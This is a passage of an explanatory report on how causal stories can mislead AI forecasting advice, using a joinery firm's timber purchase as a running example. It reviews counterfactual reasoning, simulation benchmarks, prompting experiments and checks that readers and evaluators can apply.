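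With the story prompt, 11 of the 12 models scored worse on the larger set and 10 of the 12 scored worse on the smaller one. Qwen3-235B scored slightly better with stories on both sets. The losses varied widely, and DeepSeek V3 did worse than someone who answers 50% to every question.

Stories did not make every model in Lu's experiment overconfident. In the story condition, the two Claude models were too cautious, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. The prompts also differed in more than their form. Only the direct prompt asked the model to weigh factors on both sides, and the script had to treat the outcome as already settled. The experiment shows that asking for a story can reduce accuracy even when the model has the same news articles. It doesn't show that a causal chain would have the same effect, because the stories were fictional conversations. All 12 models date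 from 2025 or earlier.

### Forecasters who were too sceptical

In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Alexander. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a prize of a million dollars. Alexander cites it as an example of a forecast that was too low.

A single miss, such as Silver's 2% for Trump, is weak evidence of bad forecasting. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some of the experts he mentions don't think there is a real problem. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported on forecasts of how well models would do by June 2025 on three tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Experts in the field had assigned probabilities of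 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, respectively, to the results that models achieved. Superforecasters had underestimated progress even more.

Even if each of the experts' three figures was reasonable, multiplying them would have been the wrong way to estimate the chance of all three results, because better models tend to do better on all three tests. The product is 2.3%, which could have led a sceptic to dismiss a prediction of all three as a string of unlikely events. Asking an AI for a second opinion might not have helped with the Millennium problem, since human and AI forecasters made the same mistake.

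The firm should therefore be careful about dismissing a price rise just because the advisor's route to it is improbable. But the forecasters were wrong about an endpoint that AI could have reached by solving any of the unsolved problems. A detailed story in which a particular company solved a particular problem by a particular method would have been much less likely. If timber forecasters had a similar record of missing price jumps, the firm would have good reason to raise the 5% probability it gives to other routes, but much less reason to believe in the fires.

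## Counterfactual reasoning and simulated worlds

If prices rise and the advisor blames the Canadian fires, it is also claiming that prices would have stayed lower without severe fires. A claim about what would have happened had something been different is called a counterfactual. Forecasting tournaments can't score counterfactuals, because there is no actual outcome to check them against. Scholars of world politics have therefore proposed standards for judging them by argument and evidence. More recently, researchers have turned to simulated worlds, where they can change one thing and run events again.

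### Six standards for alternative histories

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin set out six criteria for judging counterfactuals. *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (Virmajoki, 2020) discusses them one by one. Two contributors to the 1996 book examined the claim that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 if President Kennedy had shown more resolve beforehand. The table applies the criteria to that claim.

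| Criterion | Applied to the Kennedy claim |
|---|---|
| Clarity: say exactly what changes and what follows from it | "More resolve" could mean sending American forces to support the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, or taking a harder line over Berlin. These might have had different effects. |
| Logical consistency: the steps must be compatible with one another and with the change | If American forces had overthrown Cuba's government in 1961, there would probably have been no missiles, but Khrushchev's opinion of Kennedy would not have been the reason. |
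| Minimal change: alter as few known facts as possible | One different decision by Kennedy alters little. Replacing Khrushchev as well would alter much more. |
| Fit with accepted theory | Deterrence theory holds that firmness discourages challenges, but a threat can also frighten an opponent into arming. |
| Fit with accepted statistics | In comparable disputes, challenges should have been rarer after a firm response than after a weak one. |
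| Testable implications | Soviet records should show that Khrushchev doubted Kennedy's resolve. |

The last test weakened the claim most. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, reports that evidence from the Gorbachev era suggested the opposite. Khrushchev seems to have sent the missiles in secret because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop the ships. By then the claim had long been conventional wisdom. According to Lebow, it helped shape later American decisions, including the intervention in Vietnam.

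An AI advisor can largely meet the first four criteria by writing carefully and choosing a suitable theory. Tetlock and Belkin themselves found it disturbing that each school of thought could support its own favourite counterfactuals. The last two criteria are harder to meet with a good story alone, because they require records of what happened in other cases or evidence that someone has to find.

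Scholars also disagree about how strict the standards should be. Lebow thinks many of the criteria social scientists have proposed are unrealistic and too restrictive. Virmajoki objects to treating minimal change as a universal rule, because even a far-fetched change can identify a real cause if it would have altered the outcome. The rule is still useful in practice, since there are few real cases to compare with a far-fetched history.

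### Cotenability

The second criterion includes cotenability, the requirement that the supposed change and the assumptions supporting the argument could both be true. The standard example is the economic historian Robert Fogel's claim that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railways. One possible argument for this is that someone would have invented the internal combustion engine earlier. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that predicts cars 50 years earlier should also predict railways, which the argument assumes were never built. The objection shows only that Fogel could not rely on that argument, and his claim could still be right.

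Virmajoki thinks the demand goes too far if it requires the change itself to be likely under our theories. Suppose a colony of bacteria doubles every hour and has just reached 4,000. Given its starting size, it could not have reached 8,000 by then. But if there had been 8,000, there would clearly have been 16,000 an hour later. Similarly, someone could assume there were no railways and ask how much growth depended on them. Elster's objection is stronger if the question is what a realistic America without railways would have been like.

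An advisor can break the rule without obviously contradicting itself. Suppose it tells the joinery firm that European prices would have stayed flat if Canada had not cut its logging quotas after the fires, because American builders would have had all the Canadian timber they wanted. The advisor keeps the severe fires in its scenario but assumes that the forests, roads and sawmills could still have supplied timber as usual. If the fires were bad enough to make the authorities cut quotas, supplies might have fallen even without the cut.

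### Imagining how history could have gone differently

A counterfactual can also become more convincing just because someone describes it in detail. Lebow recounts an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when all the more violent endings became impossible. These are logically the same moment, but the experts saw substantially more room for a different outcome when they answered the second question.

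Suppose an expert estimates that, as of a certain day, the chance of a peaceful ending was 85%. The chance of a more violent ending must then have been 15%. If the same expert thinks about the ways fighting could have started and then puts the chance of a more violent ending at 30%, the two estimates add up to 115%.

In 2001, Tetlock and Lebow reported that experts who unpacked alternative histories also judged them more probable, as support theory predicts.

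Unpacking may still correct a different mistake. Lebow argues that people tend to see the past as more settled than the future, and that thinking about alternatives can counteract this. An expert whose estimate rises from 15% to 30% may therefore have judged the danger in 1962 more accurately. If the firm asks its advisor for six ways a price jump could have been avoided, it may likewise learn something about the market, or it may just come to feel that the jump was avoidable.

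### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

A link probability is a conditional forecast, so it gives the chance that prices will rise after a shortage, but not the shortage's effect on prices. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes even if voting for them has no effect on the economy, because an already bad economy could help them win and then stay bad.

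Some invented figures make this clearer. Suppose that the economy before the election is equally likely to be weak or strong. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is weak and 40% of the time if it is strong. Whoever wins, a weak economy has a 70% chance of being bad the next year, and a strong one has a 20% chance. Two-thirds of Democratic wins then follow a weak economy, but only a quarter of Republican wins do:

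P(bad | Democrats win) = 2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.53

P(bad | Republicans win) = 1/4 × 0.7 + 3/4 × 0.2 = 0.325

The conditional forecasts differ by about 21 percentage points, although the election result changes nothing. To find the causal effect, the forecaster has to imagine setting the winner from outside, without changing how likely a weak economy was beforehand. The usual notation for this is "do":

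P(bad | do(Democrats win)) = 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.45

The figure for the Republicans is also 0.45, so the effect is zero.

The experts Alexander spoke to think a causal forecast is essentially a combination of conditional forecasts. To forecast an election's effect, a forecaster can list background conditions, such as a weak economy or a war, and estimate the outcome for each combination of conditions under each election result. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the list omits an important common cause. It can also miss part of the effect if it holds fixed something the election changed, such as a tax law passed afterwards.

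In the timber case, a building boom in Europe could both empty the Nordic mills and push prices up. A shortage would then be a good warning of a price rise even if it did little to cause the rise. That is enough for a joinery firm deciding whether to stock up, because its purchase won't affect prices. A government that released timber from state forests to keep prices down would need the causal forecast. If it relied on the conditional one, the release might lower prices less than it expected.

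### Running the same world again

In 2017, IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a programme called FOCUS to study counterfactual forecasts, which organisations often rely on when they draw lessons from failure. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* gives the example of a review that concludes that analysts would have avoided a mistake if they had double-checked their assumptions. Nobody can rerun the past to check this, so the programme proposed using simulations, including computer-played games from the strategy series *Civilization*. Forecasters would read about a game and then judge how it would have gone if something in it had been different.

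According to IARPA's *Intelligence Value*, hundreds of people made predictions in complex simulations, and the programme helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly. But this summary gives no accuracy figures and doesn't name the methods that worked. Charles River Analytics' *The “What If” Continuum* describes one contractor's $4.5 million project to help analysts reason about several possible paths. These public descriptions are good evidence that a simulation can test counterfactual reasoning, but very weak evidence for any particular way of improving it.

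The Forecasting Research Institute now applies the same idea to language models. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) describes its benchmark, which uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on *Civilization* in which several computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers stop a game at turn 60 and give the model a written report of the game's state and history. The model forecasts what will happen, and the researchers then let the game continue. To test a causal forecast, they edit the saved game, for example by giving one civilisation 500 extra gold or changing its government to a republic, and resume play.

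In trials of these two changes, all nine main models made somewhat more accurate forecasts on average when they knew about the change. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 with no added condition and 0.165 with a condition that had no content. With the real change to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, which is worse than always answering 50%. The researchers took this as a sign that the model responded to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". It also shows that a model can take a condition into account and forecast much worse as a result. The researchers described these tests as demonstrations. In their trial with people, which was also small, ten participants answered 24 questions, and their average forecasts were no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

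### What replaying shows about conditional forecasts

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark in November in a second paper, *ForecastBench-Sim*. They tested 24 models and replayed each starting point 1,000 times, with different random events each time. If something happens in 60 of the 1,000 replays, its probability is about 6%. A model that answered 30% would get an error of (0.30 − 0.06)², or 0.058, whatever happened in any single game. This avoids much of the difficulty of scoring conditional forecasts in the real world.

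For the conditional questions, the researchers first asked each model about an event in a Freeciv game. They then revealed one fact about what happened after turn 60 and asked again. When the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move them, and on average their forecasts were no more accurate than before.

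| Forecast for the conditional questions | Average error |
|---|---|
| The 24 models, after learning the fact | 0.119 |
| How often such events happened in other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 |
| The event's true probability before the fact, ignoring the fact | 0.015 |

The last row suggests that most of the error came from the models' poor estimates of how likely the events were to begin with. No model beat the second row, although the comparison is a little unfair because the models had not seen the other games. An advisor with the same weakness could correctly tell the joinery firm that a shortage makes a price rise more likely, but still give a bad forecast because it didn't know how often prices rise.

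The models did better on causal questions about epidemics. In a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people, the researchers asked how many would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of them received a vaccine. All 23 models in this comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models were generally more accurate. But when forecasting the epidemic without the vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations that used only the information in the report.

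Rare events are especially relevant to long causal chains. In Micropolis, a version of the city-building game SimCity, the researchers picked 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less. Their true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. Part of this error comes from selecting rare events, because any imprecise forecaster will tend to overestimate them. On Freeciv questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, every model's forecasts were too low on average, so the models were not simply inclined to expect things to happen.

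### Growth that suddenly stops

In May 2026, the same institute had reported a more surprising result in *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026). The researchers asked models for a range of values instead of the probability of a single event. For a quantity such as the gold a civilisation would hold at a later turn, a model gave five values. One was the 90th percentile, which the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time.

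The table shows how strongly the models' general capability correlated with their accuracy. A negative figure means that more capable models did worse.

| Subject of the forecasts | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Freeciv, 30 turns ahead | +0.67 |
| Freeciv, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics with fast growth, then a decline | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth, then a similar drop | +0.61 |
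| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 American cities after 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 periods of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| American measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| American measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

The problem appeared when growth sped up and then broke off. More capable models recognised the growth better and raised their upper estimates to match it, which made their forecasts much worse when the growth stopped. A drop after steady growth did not have this effect. For the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation tests, the researchers chose periods when they knew a trend had broken, so those results don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The measles data are better evidence of its frequency because they cover every usable season from 1928 to 1962.

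Yes-or-no questions can hide this error. If the outcome is below a model's 90th percentile, the penalty for that estimate is:

(1 − 0.9) × (estimate − outcome)

Suppose the outcome is 100. A model that estimated 1,000 receives a penalty of 90, and one that estimated 10,000 receives a penalty of 990. Both could have answered "almost certainly" when asked whether the outcome would be above 50, and received the same good score. More capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions about Freeciv.

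Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the failures. When Merrill and colleagues asked models directly about the periods of hyperinflation, the models recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 tests. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them. Its forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times the actual figure. People reading an AI system's advice should therefore not assume that a possibility has affected the forecast just because the answer mentions it.

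The November results make the May finding less general. On Freeciv questions that asked for a range, Lee and colleagues found that more capable models did better at every time horizon, with an overall correlation of 0.59. The November study used different models and compared each forecast with 1,000 replays, and its furthest forecasts were 150 turns ahead instead of 210. Any of these differences may explain the reversal.

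They also found that the models' upper estimates were usually too low. Outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated 75th percentile estimate 25% of the time. They exceeded the models' estimates 56% of the time at the furthest horizon in Freeciv and 82% of the time for measles 20 weeks ahead. This can be consistent with the May results if models usually guess too low but occasionally far too high, because a few enormous errors can dominate an average. Even so, correcting every AI forecast of growth downwards would be a mistake.

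### How far the results carry over

The measles comparison is the best evidence that a weakness found in a simulation can also matter outside it, since the upper estimates were too low in both. The evidence that models that forecast well in the game also forecast well in general is more mixed. In November, Lee and colleagues compared their ranking of models with three rankings based on real events. The correlations were 0.90 with Metaculus's ranking, 0.86 with Prophet Arena's and 0.37 with ForecastBench's. After they controlled for the models' general capability, the remaining relationships were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The benchmark may therefore reveal little about a model's forecasting skill that its general capability doesn't already predict.

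Alexander makes a more modest case for Freeciv, which is that the real world is harder to forecast but the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts might be similar in both. This is plausible, though nobody has yet shown it. The gaps might differ because Freeciv's rules are fixed and its players follow programmed strategies, whereas Canadian officials can change their policy when they see timber prices rising.

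When researchers add 500 gold to a saved game, they tell the model exactly what they changed, and nothing in the game caused the change. Real quota cuts, however, have causes that may also affect prices. A model could forecast the effect of the gold perfectly and still fail to identify a building boom as the cause of both the timber shortage and the price rise.

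## Checks a reader of AI advice can make

The joinery firm can question its advisor before it buys, even though it can't replay the timber market a thousand times. The table gives a procedure. The answers in it are invented, like the story, and the link probabilities are the ones the firm used earlier.

| Check | What the firm asks | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate claims | "List every event your advice depends on, with a date and an amount for each." | Five events, including "Nordic mills deliver at least a quarter of next year's orders over a month late" |
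| The ending without the story | In a new conversation: "How likely are European timber prices to rise at least 40% within two years?" | 8% |
| Base rate | "In what share of past two-year periods did they rise that much? Name your source." | About 5% |
| Links | "How likely is each event, supposing that all the earlier ones have happened?" | 50%, 40%, 50%, 40% and 30% |
| Other routes | "How likely is the price rise if the first four events do not all happen?" | 5%, mainly from storms, strikes and a European building boom |
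| Other endings | "Describe the likeliest way for prices to stay flat or fall." | High interest rates slow housebuilding, and mills can't sell their stock |
| Failure | "It is two years from now and the purchase was a mistake. Explain why." | Prices barely moved, some of the wood warped, and the firm had to borrow to pay wages |

The links and the other routes together give a 6% probability of a price rise, of which the fire story accounts for 1.2 percentage points. The firm now has three estimates of that probability (5%, 6% and 8%) instead of only a story. The evidence for the procedure comes from tests of individual checks, and some checks have much better support than others.

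### Claims that change from "could" to "will"

Once the firm has a list of separate claims, it can compare each one with what the advisor based it on. Suppose the advisor cites a Canadian ministry that "may review" logging quotas after a bad fire season, but writes in the timber answer that "the authorities will cut logging quotas". If similar wording leads a reader to treat steps 2, 3 and 4 as certain, the reader's estimate of the chain's probability rises from 1.2% to 15%.

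An announced plan may be carried out late or not at all. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. Some asked whether a large institution would do what it had announced within about three months. The answer was almost always no, because bodies such as the European Union work slowly. This was an informal observation, and the Canadian authorities have longer to act in the joinery firm's case, two years rather than three months.

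The case for this check is mainly arithmetic, since no experiment is needed to show that "could" and "will" mean different probabilities. The check can catch only overstatements that a reader can trace to a source.

### A forecast without the story

The firm should ask about the price rise in a new conversation, because the old one still contains the story and the model would continue from it. The closest evidence is Lu's experiment, in which most models forecast less accurately when they had to write the forecast as a fictional script. The manager should also leave out worries and gut feelings, because including them made one model's probabilities much less coherent in Andrews and Sarkar's tests.

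Starting over probably does little harm if the model can search for news. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket, asking for forecasts at several dates before each outcome. Access to past news and other research tools made all 12 more accurate, while access to their own notes from earlier dates helped only six. Every model was less accurate than the market price, so a reader should also look for a prediction market on the question, though there may be none for the firm's.

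A model may repeat its mistake in a new conversation. Bosse and colleagues used three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro to check how their questions had turned out. Those agents alone would have declared none of the questions impossible to settle, but a human expert who checked 100 of the questions found three that were. An agent running on a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, caught one of the three. Agreement between several copies of one model is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the firm should also put its question to another company's model.

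Asking a model the same question several times can help show what its forecast depends on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times from the same scouting reports. They then looked for cruxes, factual questions on which two forecasts disagreed and whose answers might have changed the conclusion. They also asked the models to name the cruxes in advance. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one model suggested free throws, but one of the actual disagreements was about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

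The researchers grouped questions with the same meaning. In the main test, only 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes, compared with 39.2% when the researchers shuffled the two labels at random. Reading a single forecast was a better guide than asking in advance, but it still missed many cruxes. The models were fairly small, and the study didn't test whether knowing the cruxes helps a person decide.

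The firm could therefore ask for the price forecast in five new conversations and compare the reasons, rather than rely on asking "What does your forecast depend on?" If the forecasts range from 4% to 20% and the reasons differ over how much spare capacity Nordic mills have, that capacity is worth looking up.

### Base rates and other prompts

A base rate can correct a tendency to overestimate how likely events are. The models Bosse and colleagues tested gave average forecasts between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events occurred. The base rate for price jumps depends on the years and the type of timber, so the firm should ask the advisor to list the past jumps it counted. The firm should then check a few of them against a published price index.

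Weak experimental evidence also supports asking for base rates. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 forecasting questions, first with a plain prompt and then with 37 altered versions. A second experiment added longer prompts and two early reasoning models. The table shows how some of the changes affected the Brier score. Lower scores are better, so a negative figure means the forecasts improved.

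| What the prompt told the model to do | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened, then adjust | −0.011 |
| List reasons for and against | −0.009 |
| Imagine that the event has happened, then that it hasn't, and explain each | −0.008 |
| Earn a tip of up to $100 for a good forecast | +0.006 |
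| Break the question into parts, estimate each and combine them | +0.008 |
| Give new odds supposing that each of two or three related statements is true | +0.023 |
| Start with a prior probability and update it with each piece of information | +0.030 |
| Write five candidate answers, evaluate them and choose one | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the three harmful effects at the bottom were statistically clear. In a simpler analysis that didn't account for differences between questions or between models, the two prompts at the top also showed a small benefit. Neither telling the model how much the forecast mattered to the user's career nor combining all the promising prompts into one had a measurable effect.

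The harmful results are a reason to avoid elaborate instructions. Superforecasters wrote the prompt about related statements, and it resembles the firm's questions about links. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that models told to update a prior imitated the form of Bayesian reasoning without doing it. All the models dated from 2024 and had only the question to work from, so current models that search for evidence may respond differently. Asking for a base rate is still an easy check that probably helps a little.

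### What the links are good for

Research on breaking estimates into parts gives only mixed support for multiplying the probabilities of a chain's links. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Using parts improved the estimates of five of the six very large quantities. For the annual number of car accidents in the United States, direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and estimates from parts by a factor of 1.9.

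Breaking the quantity into parts made estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. The typical error for the number of Argentines who move to the United States each year grew from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend the method for extreme quantities that people are very unsure about, provided the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The timber chain may not meet that condition, because the firm can estimate the ending directly from past prices but knows almost nothing about Canadian quotas.

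Breaking a question into parts can also help a forecaster see what to look up. Bosse and colleagues had an agent write three to five subquestions for each of 500 of their questions, then research and forecast each subquestion. Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it was given this material before its final forecast. It did better with the subquestions in 94.4% of random resamples, so the gain is likely but not certain. The extra research was also two days more recent, which may account for part of the gain.

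The firm should therefore use the links to guide its research and check the direct forecast, but not replace that forecast with the product of the links' probabilities. It should ask for all five figures in one message, because doing so made one model's figures much more consistent with each other in an earlier experiment. Each question must assume that the previous events have happened, or the firm may commit the multiple-stage fallacy.

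To choose which link to investigate, the firm can borrow from the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees method. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked which earlier events would most change each person's estimate, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of the extinction risk would change depending on whether it happened.

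A question counts as informative if its answer would, on average, change the forecast a lot. A question about an event that would greatly change the forecast but will almost certainly not happen therefore scores low. Among questions due for an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This result depends on eight people's guesses about how they would change their minds, and the method took a lot of work.

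The joinery firm can use its own figures to calculate how far the answer to a question would move its forecast of a price rise. News about the fires would move the forecast by only one percentage point. Learning whether all of the first four events had happened would move it by almost two points on average, because there is a 4% chance of a jump to 30% and a 96% chance of a drop to 5%. The firm should do this calculation itself, since models seem to be poor at picking informative questions. CruxBench measures how far the answer to a model's chosen question moves a prediction market, and Reber and colleagues report that the best model barely beat a baseline that picked the moment at random.

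### Stories with other endings

An advisor that can write a convincing chain of events leading to higher prices can usually write one leading to lower prices too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this point more generally in 2025, writing that "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing". The forum post *[Linkpost] Galaxy brain resistance* quotes his definition of galaxy brain resistance as how hard it is to misuse a style of argument to defend a conclusion chosen for other reasons. Causal chains have little of this resistance, because their author can choose each step from a huge number of plausible events.

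Buterin recommends holding firm principles that clever reasoning can't override and avoiding incentives that distort one's thinking. The joinery firm could set a limit on speculative purchases before it reads any advice, and avoid asking a timber merchant's chatbot whether to buy timber.

Asking for the opposite story shows how much weight the first one deserves. If the route to flat prices sounds just as good, the firm has learned that a good story is easy to write, not that the two outcomes are equally likely. Evidence that this exercise improves judgement is mixed. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed that alternative scenarios supplied by researchers tended to make people more confident. Listing reasons for and against had no clear effect on the models that Schoenegger and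 colleagues tested.

A more forceful version is the premortem, a meeting in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why (Klein, 2007, *Performing a Project Premortem*). Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. A review of the evidence, *The premortem*, points out that the 1989 experiment behind this figure found only that people gave about 30% more reasons; nobody had assessed whether the reasons were good.

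Later studies give the technique some support. According to the same review, 178 students evaluated a lockdown plan for a flu outbreak, and imagining failure lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons. In another experiment, teams of experienced managers and engineers identified more risks that judges rated both creative and plausible when they imagined failure than when they brainstormed. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found no clear difference between students who did the exercise alone and those who did it in groups, so a manager may not need a team.

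Imagining failure can also teach people the wrong lessons. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies, with 2,345 participants in total, in which imagining failure reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck. It did not affect whether they took action to improve their results. The joinery firm's manager might similarly blame an imagined loss on a wet Canadian summer and overlook the decision to buy without checking past prices. Lowering confidence also helps only people who were too confident. A manager who already distrusts every forecast could use the exercise to reject a sound purchase.

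### Whether to buy

Suppose that storing the timber costs the firm 50,000 euros, and that having it saves 300,000 euros if prices rise 40%. If p is the endpoint probability, buying pays on average when:

p × 300,000 > 50,000, or p > 1/6

One in six is about 16.7%, so 6% is too low to justify the purchase. At 6%, the purchase would save 18,000 euros on average and cost 50,000. The other two estimates, 5% and 8%, lead to the same decision, so the firm doesn't need to choose among them. The calculation leaves out smaller price rises, where the purchase would still save something, and price falls, which would leave the firm with overpriced stock.

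A few words could have led the firm to take steps 2, 3 and 4 as certain. It would then have calculated an endpoint probability of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 17.5%, and bought the timber instead.

The firm can also wait for news. Fires, quota cuts and American orders would not raise the probability above the one-in-six threshold, but a shortage at the mills would. Buying would then be worthwhile if timber still cost what it does today. If prices had already risen enough to halve the possible saving, the threshold would double to one in three, and it would be too late to buy.

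An improbable chain is still worth acting on if the loss would be large enough. Suppose a 40% price rise would close the workshop and cost its owners 2 million euros. The threshold for buying falls to 50,000/2,000,000, or 2.5%, so the firm should buy at a probability of 6%. Even the 1.2% chance of the fire story can justify a precaution that works only in that story, such as paying a Nordic mill 5,000 euros to reserve timber. If the reservation prevents a loss of 300,000 euros, it is worth 3,600 euros on average, which is less than its price. If it prevents a loss of 2 million, it is worth 24,000 euros.

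Such calculations are fragile because very small probabilities are hard to check. If the true chance of the fire story were 0.2%, the reservation would be worth only 4,000 euros, even if the larger loss is counted. An advisor could also justify a precaution against almost any story by describing a large enough disaster. Before paying, the firm should consider how many other threats to its survival seem just as likely. Their combined probability should roughly match how often similar workshops have closed.

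## Tests for evaluators and changes developers can make

The joinery firm can check one answer by hand, but a company that sells an AI advisor needs to know how often its model overestimates the probability of a causal story. An evaluator could measure this with the test described here, which is assembled from published methods but has not been run yet.

### A test for overrated chains

The evaluator starts with several hundred advice questions like the firm's, each about an event that will or won't happen within a few months. The model gives its advice, and the evaluator turns the story into a list of events with dates and amounts. The model then gives the following figures, each in a new session so that it can't copy an earlier answer:

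1. the probability of each event, supposing that all the earlier ones have happened;
2. the probability that all the events happen;
3. the probability of the last event, with no story in the prompt;
4. the probability of the last event, after reading the story.

The separate sessions and the comparison with the product of the links come from Paleka and colleagues. They also had a language model reject sets of questions that lacked the intended logical relation, such as a pair that weren't exact opposites. The new test needs the same check, because a model isn't inconsistent if "run short" means late deliveries in one question and empty warehouses in another.

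Suppose the advisor gives the five timber links the firm's probabilities, which multiply to 1.2%. It puts the whole chain at 10%, and the price rise at 6% without the story and 15% with it. The test would then produce these measures:

| Measure | Definition | Timber example |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | ln(stated chain probability / product of the links) | ln(0.10/0.012) = 2.1 |
| Chain above endpoint | Share of questions on which the chain probability exceeds the endpoint probability given without the story | 10% is above 6%, so this question counts |
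| Story effect | Endpoint probability with the story minus the one without it | 9 percentage points |

A log ratio of 0 means that the chain probability equals the product of the link probabilities. A positive log ratio means that the model rates the whole story as more likely than its own link estimates imply. In this example, the gap is as large as if each link were about 1.5 times as likely. The ratio doesn't show which estimates are wrong, and the link estimates could be too low, as in the multiple-stage fallacy. It is also sensitive to rounding when probabilities are tiny, and is undefined if the model answers 0. The evaluator should therefore ask for chances out of 10,000 and report the median ratio.

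Rating a chain as more probable than its endpoint is always an error, but small differences may be chance variation between sessions. Asking each question several times would show how large that variation is. The endpoint's probability has to be estimated in a session without the story. In the example, the story raised that estimate to 15%, above the chain's 10%, which would have hidden the error.

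To measure the story effect, the evaluator also needs a control text, such as an equally long description of the timber market with no causal chain. Otherwise length or general information could explain the rise in the advisor's probability. The rise may also be justified, because the story may mention a real risk that the advisor had overlooked. The evaluator can check this by scoring forecasts against outcomes over many questions. In the timber example, the story worsens the advisor's Brier score from 0.0036 to 0.0225 if prices don't rise and improves it from 0.88 to 0.72 if they do. If forecasts made with stories score worse on average than those made with control texts, the stories are misleading the advisor.

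The evaluator should write versions of each story with two, four and eight links and the same ending. Some should split an event into parts, which leaves the chain probability unchanged, and others should add new events, which normally lowers it. If the log ratio of the model's estimate to the chain probability stays the same as chains get longer, the model overrates all the stories by a similar factor. If the log ratio grows, the model isn't lowering its estimate enough for each extra condition.

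With 200 unrelated questions and an error rate of 20%, the margin of error on that rate is about 5.5 percentage points. Scoring the chain probabilities would take far more questions, since most chains fail early. Evaluators can get more trials by replaying a simulated game, where a chain with a true probability of 1.2% should occur in about 12 of 1,000 replays, give or take three or four. For distant events, Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Evaluators can use them to test coherence now and accuracy once the questions resolve.

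### Models that score each step

The proposed test measures how a model behaves over many questions. Developers can find the fault in a particular answer by using a process reward model, which scores the steps of an argument instead of only its conclusion.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All*, a 2026 paper on training such models, counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before.

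An error in one step carries into later steps, so the paper labels the whole argument up to each point, and every label after the first error also marks the argument as wrong. The scorer estimates the probability that the argument so far contains an error. The first step at which it signals an error should be the one that introduced it.

A developer can also prompt a model to score each step. The prompt in *PRISM* (2026) uses +1 for a step that is correct, 0 for one that is correct but trivial, and −1 for one that is wrong or depends on a wrong step. The model also checks the final answer.

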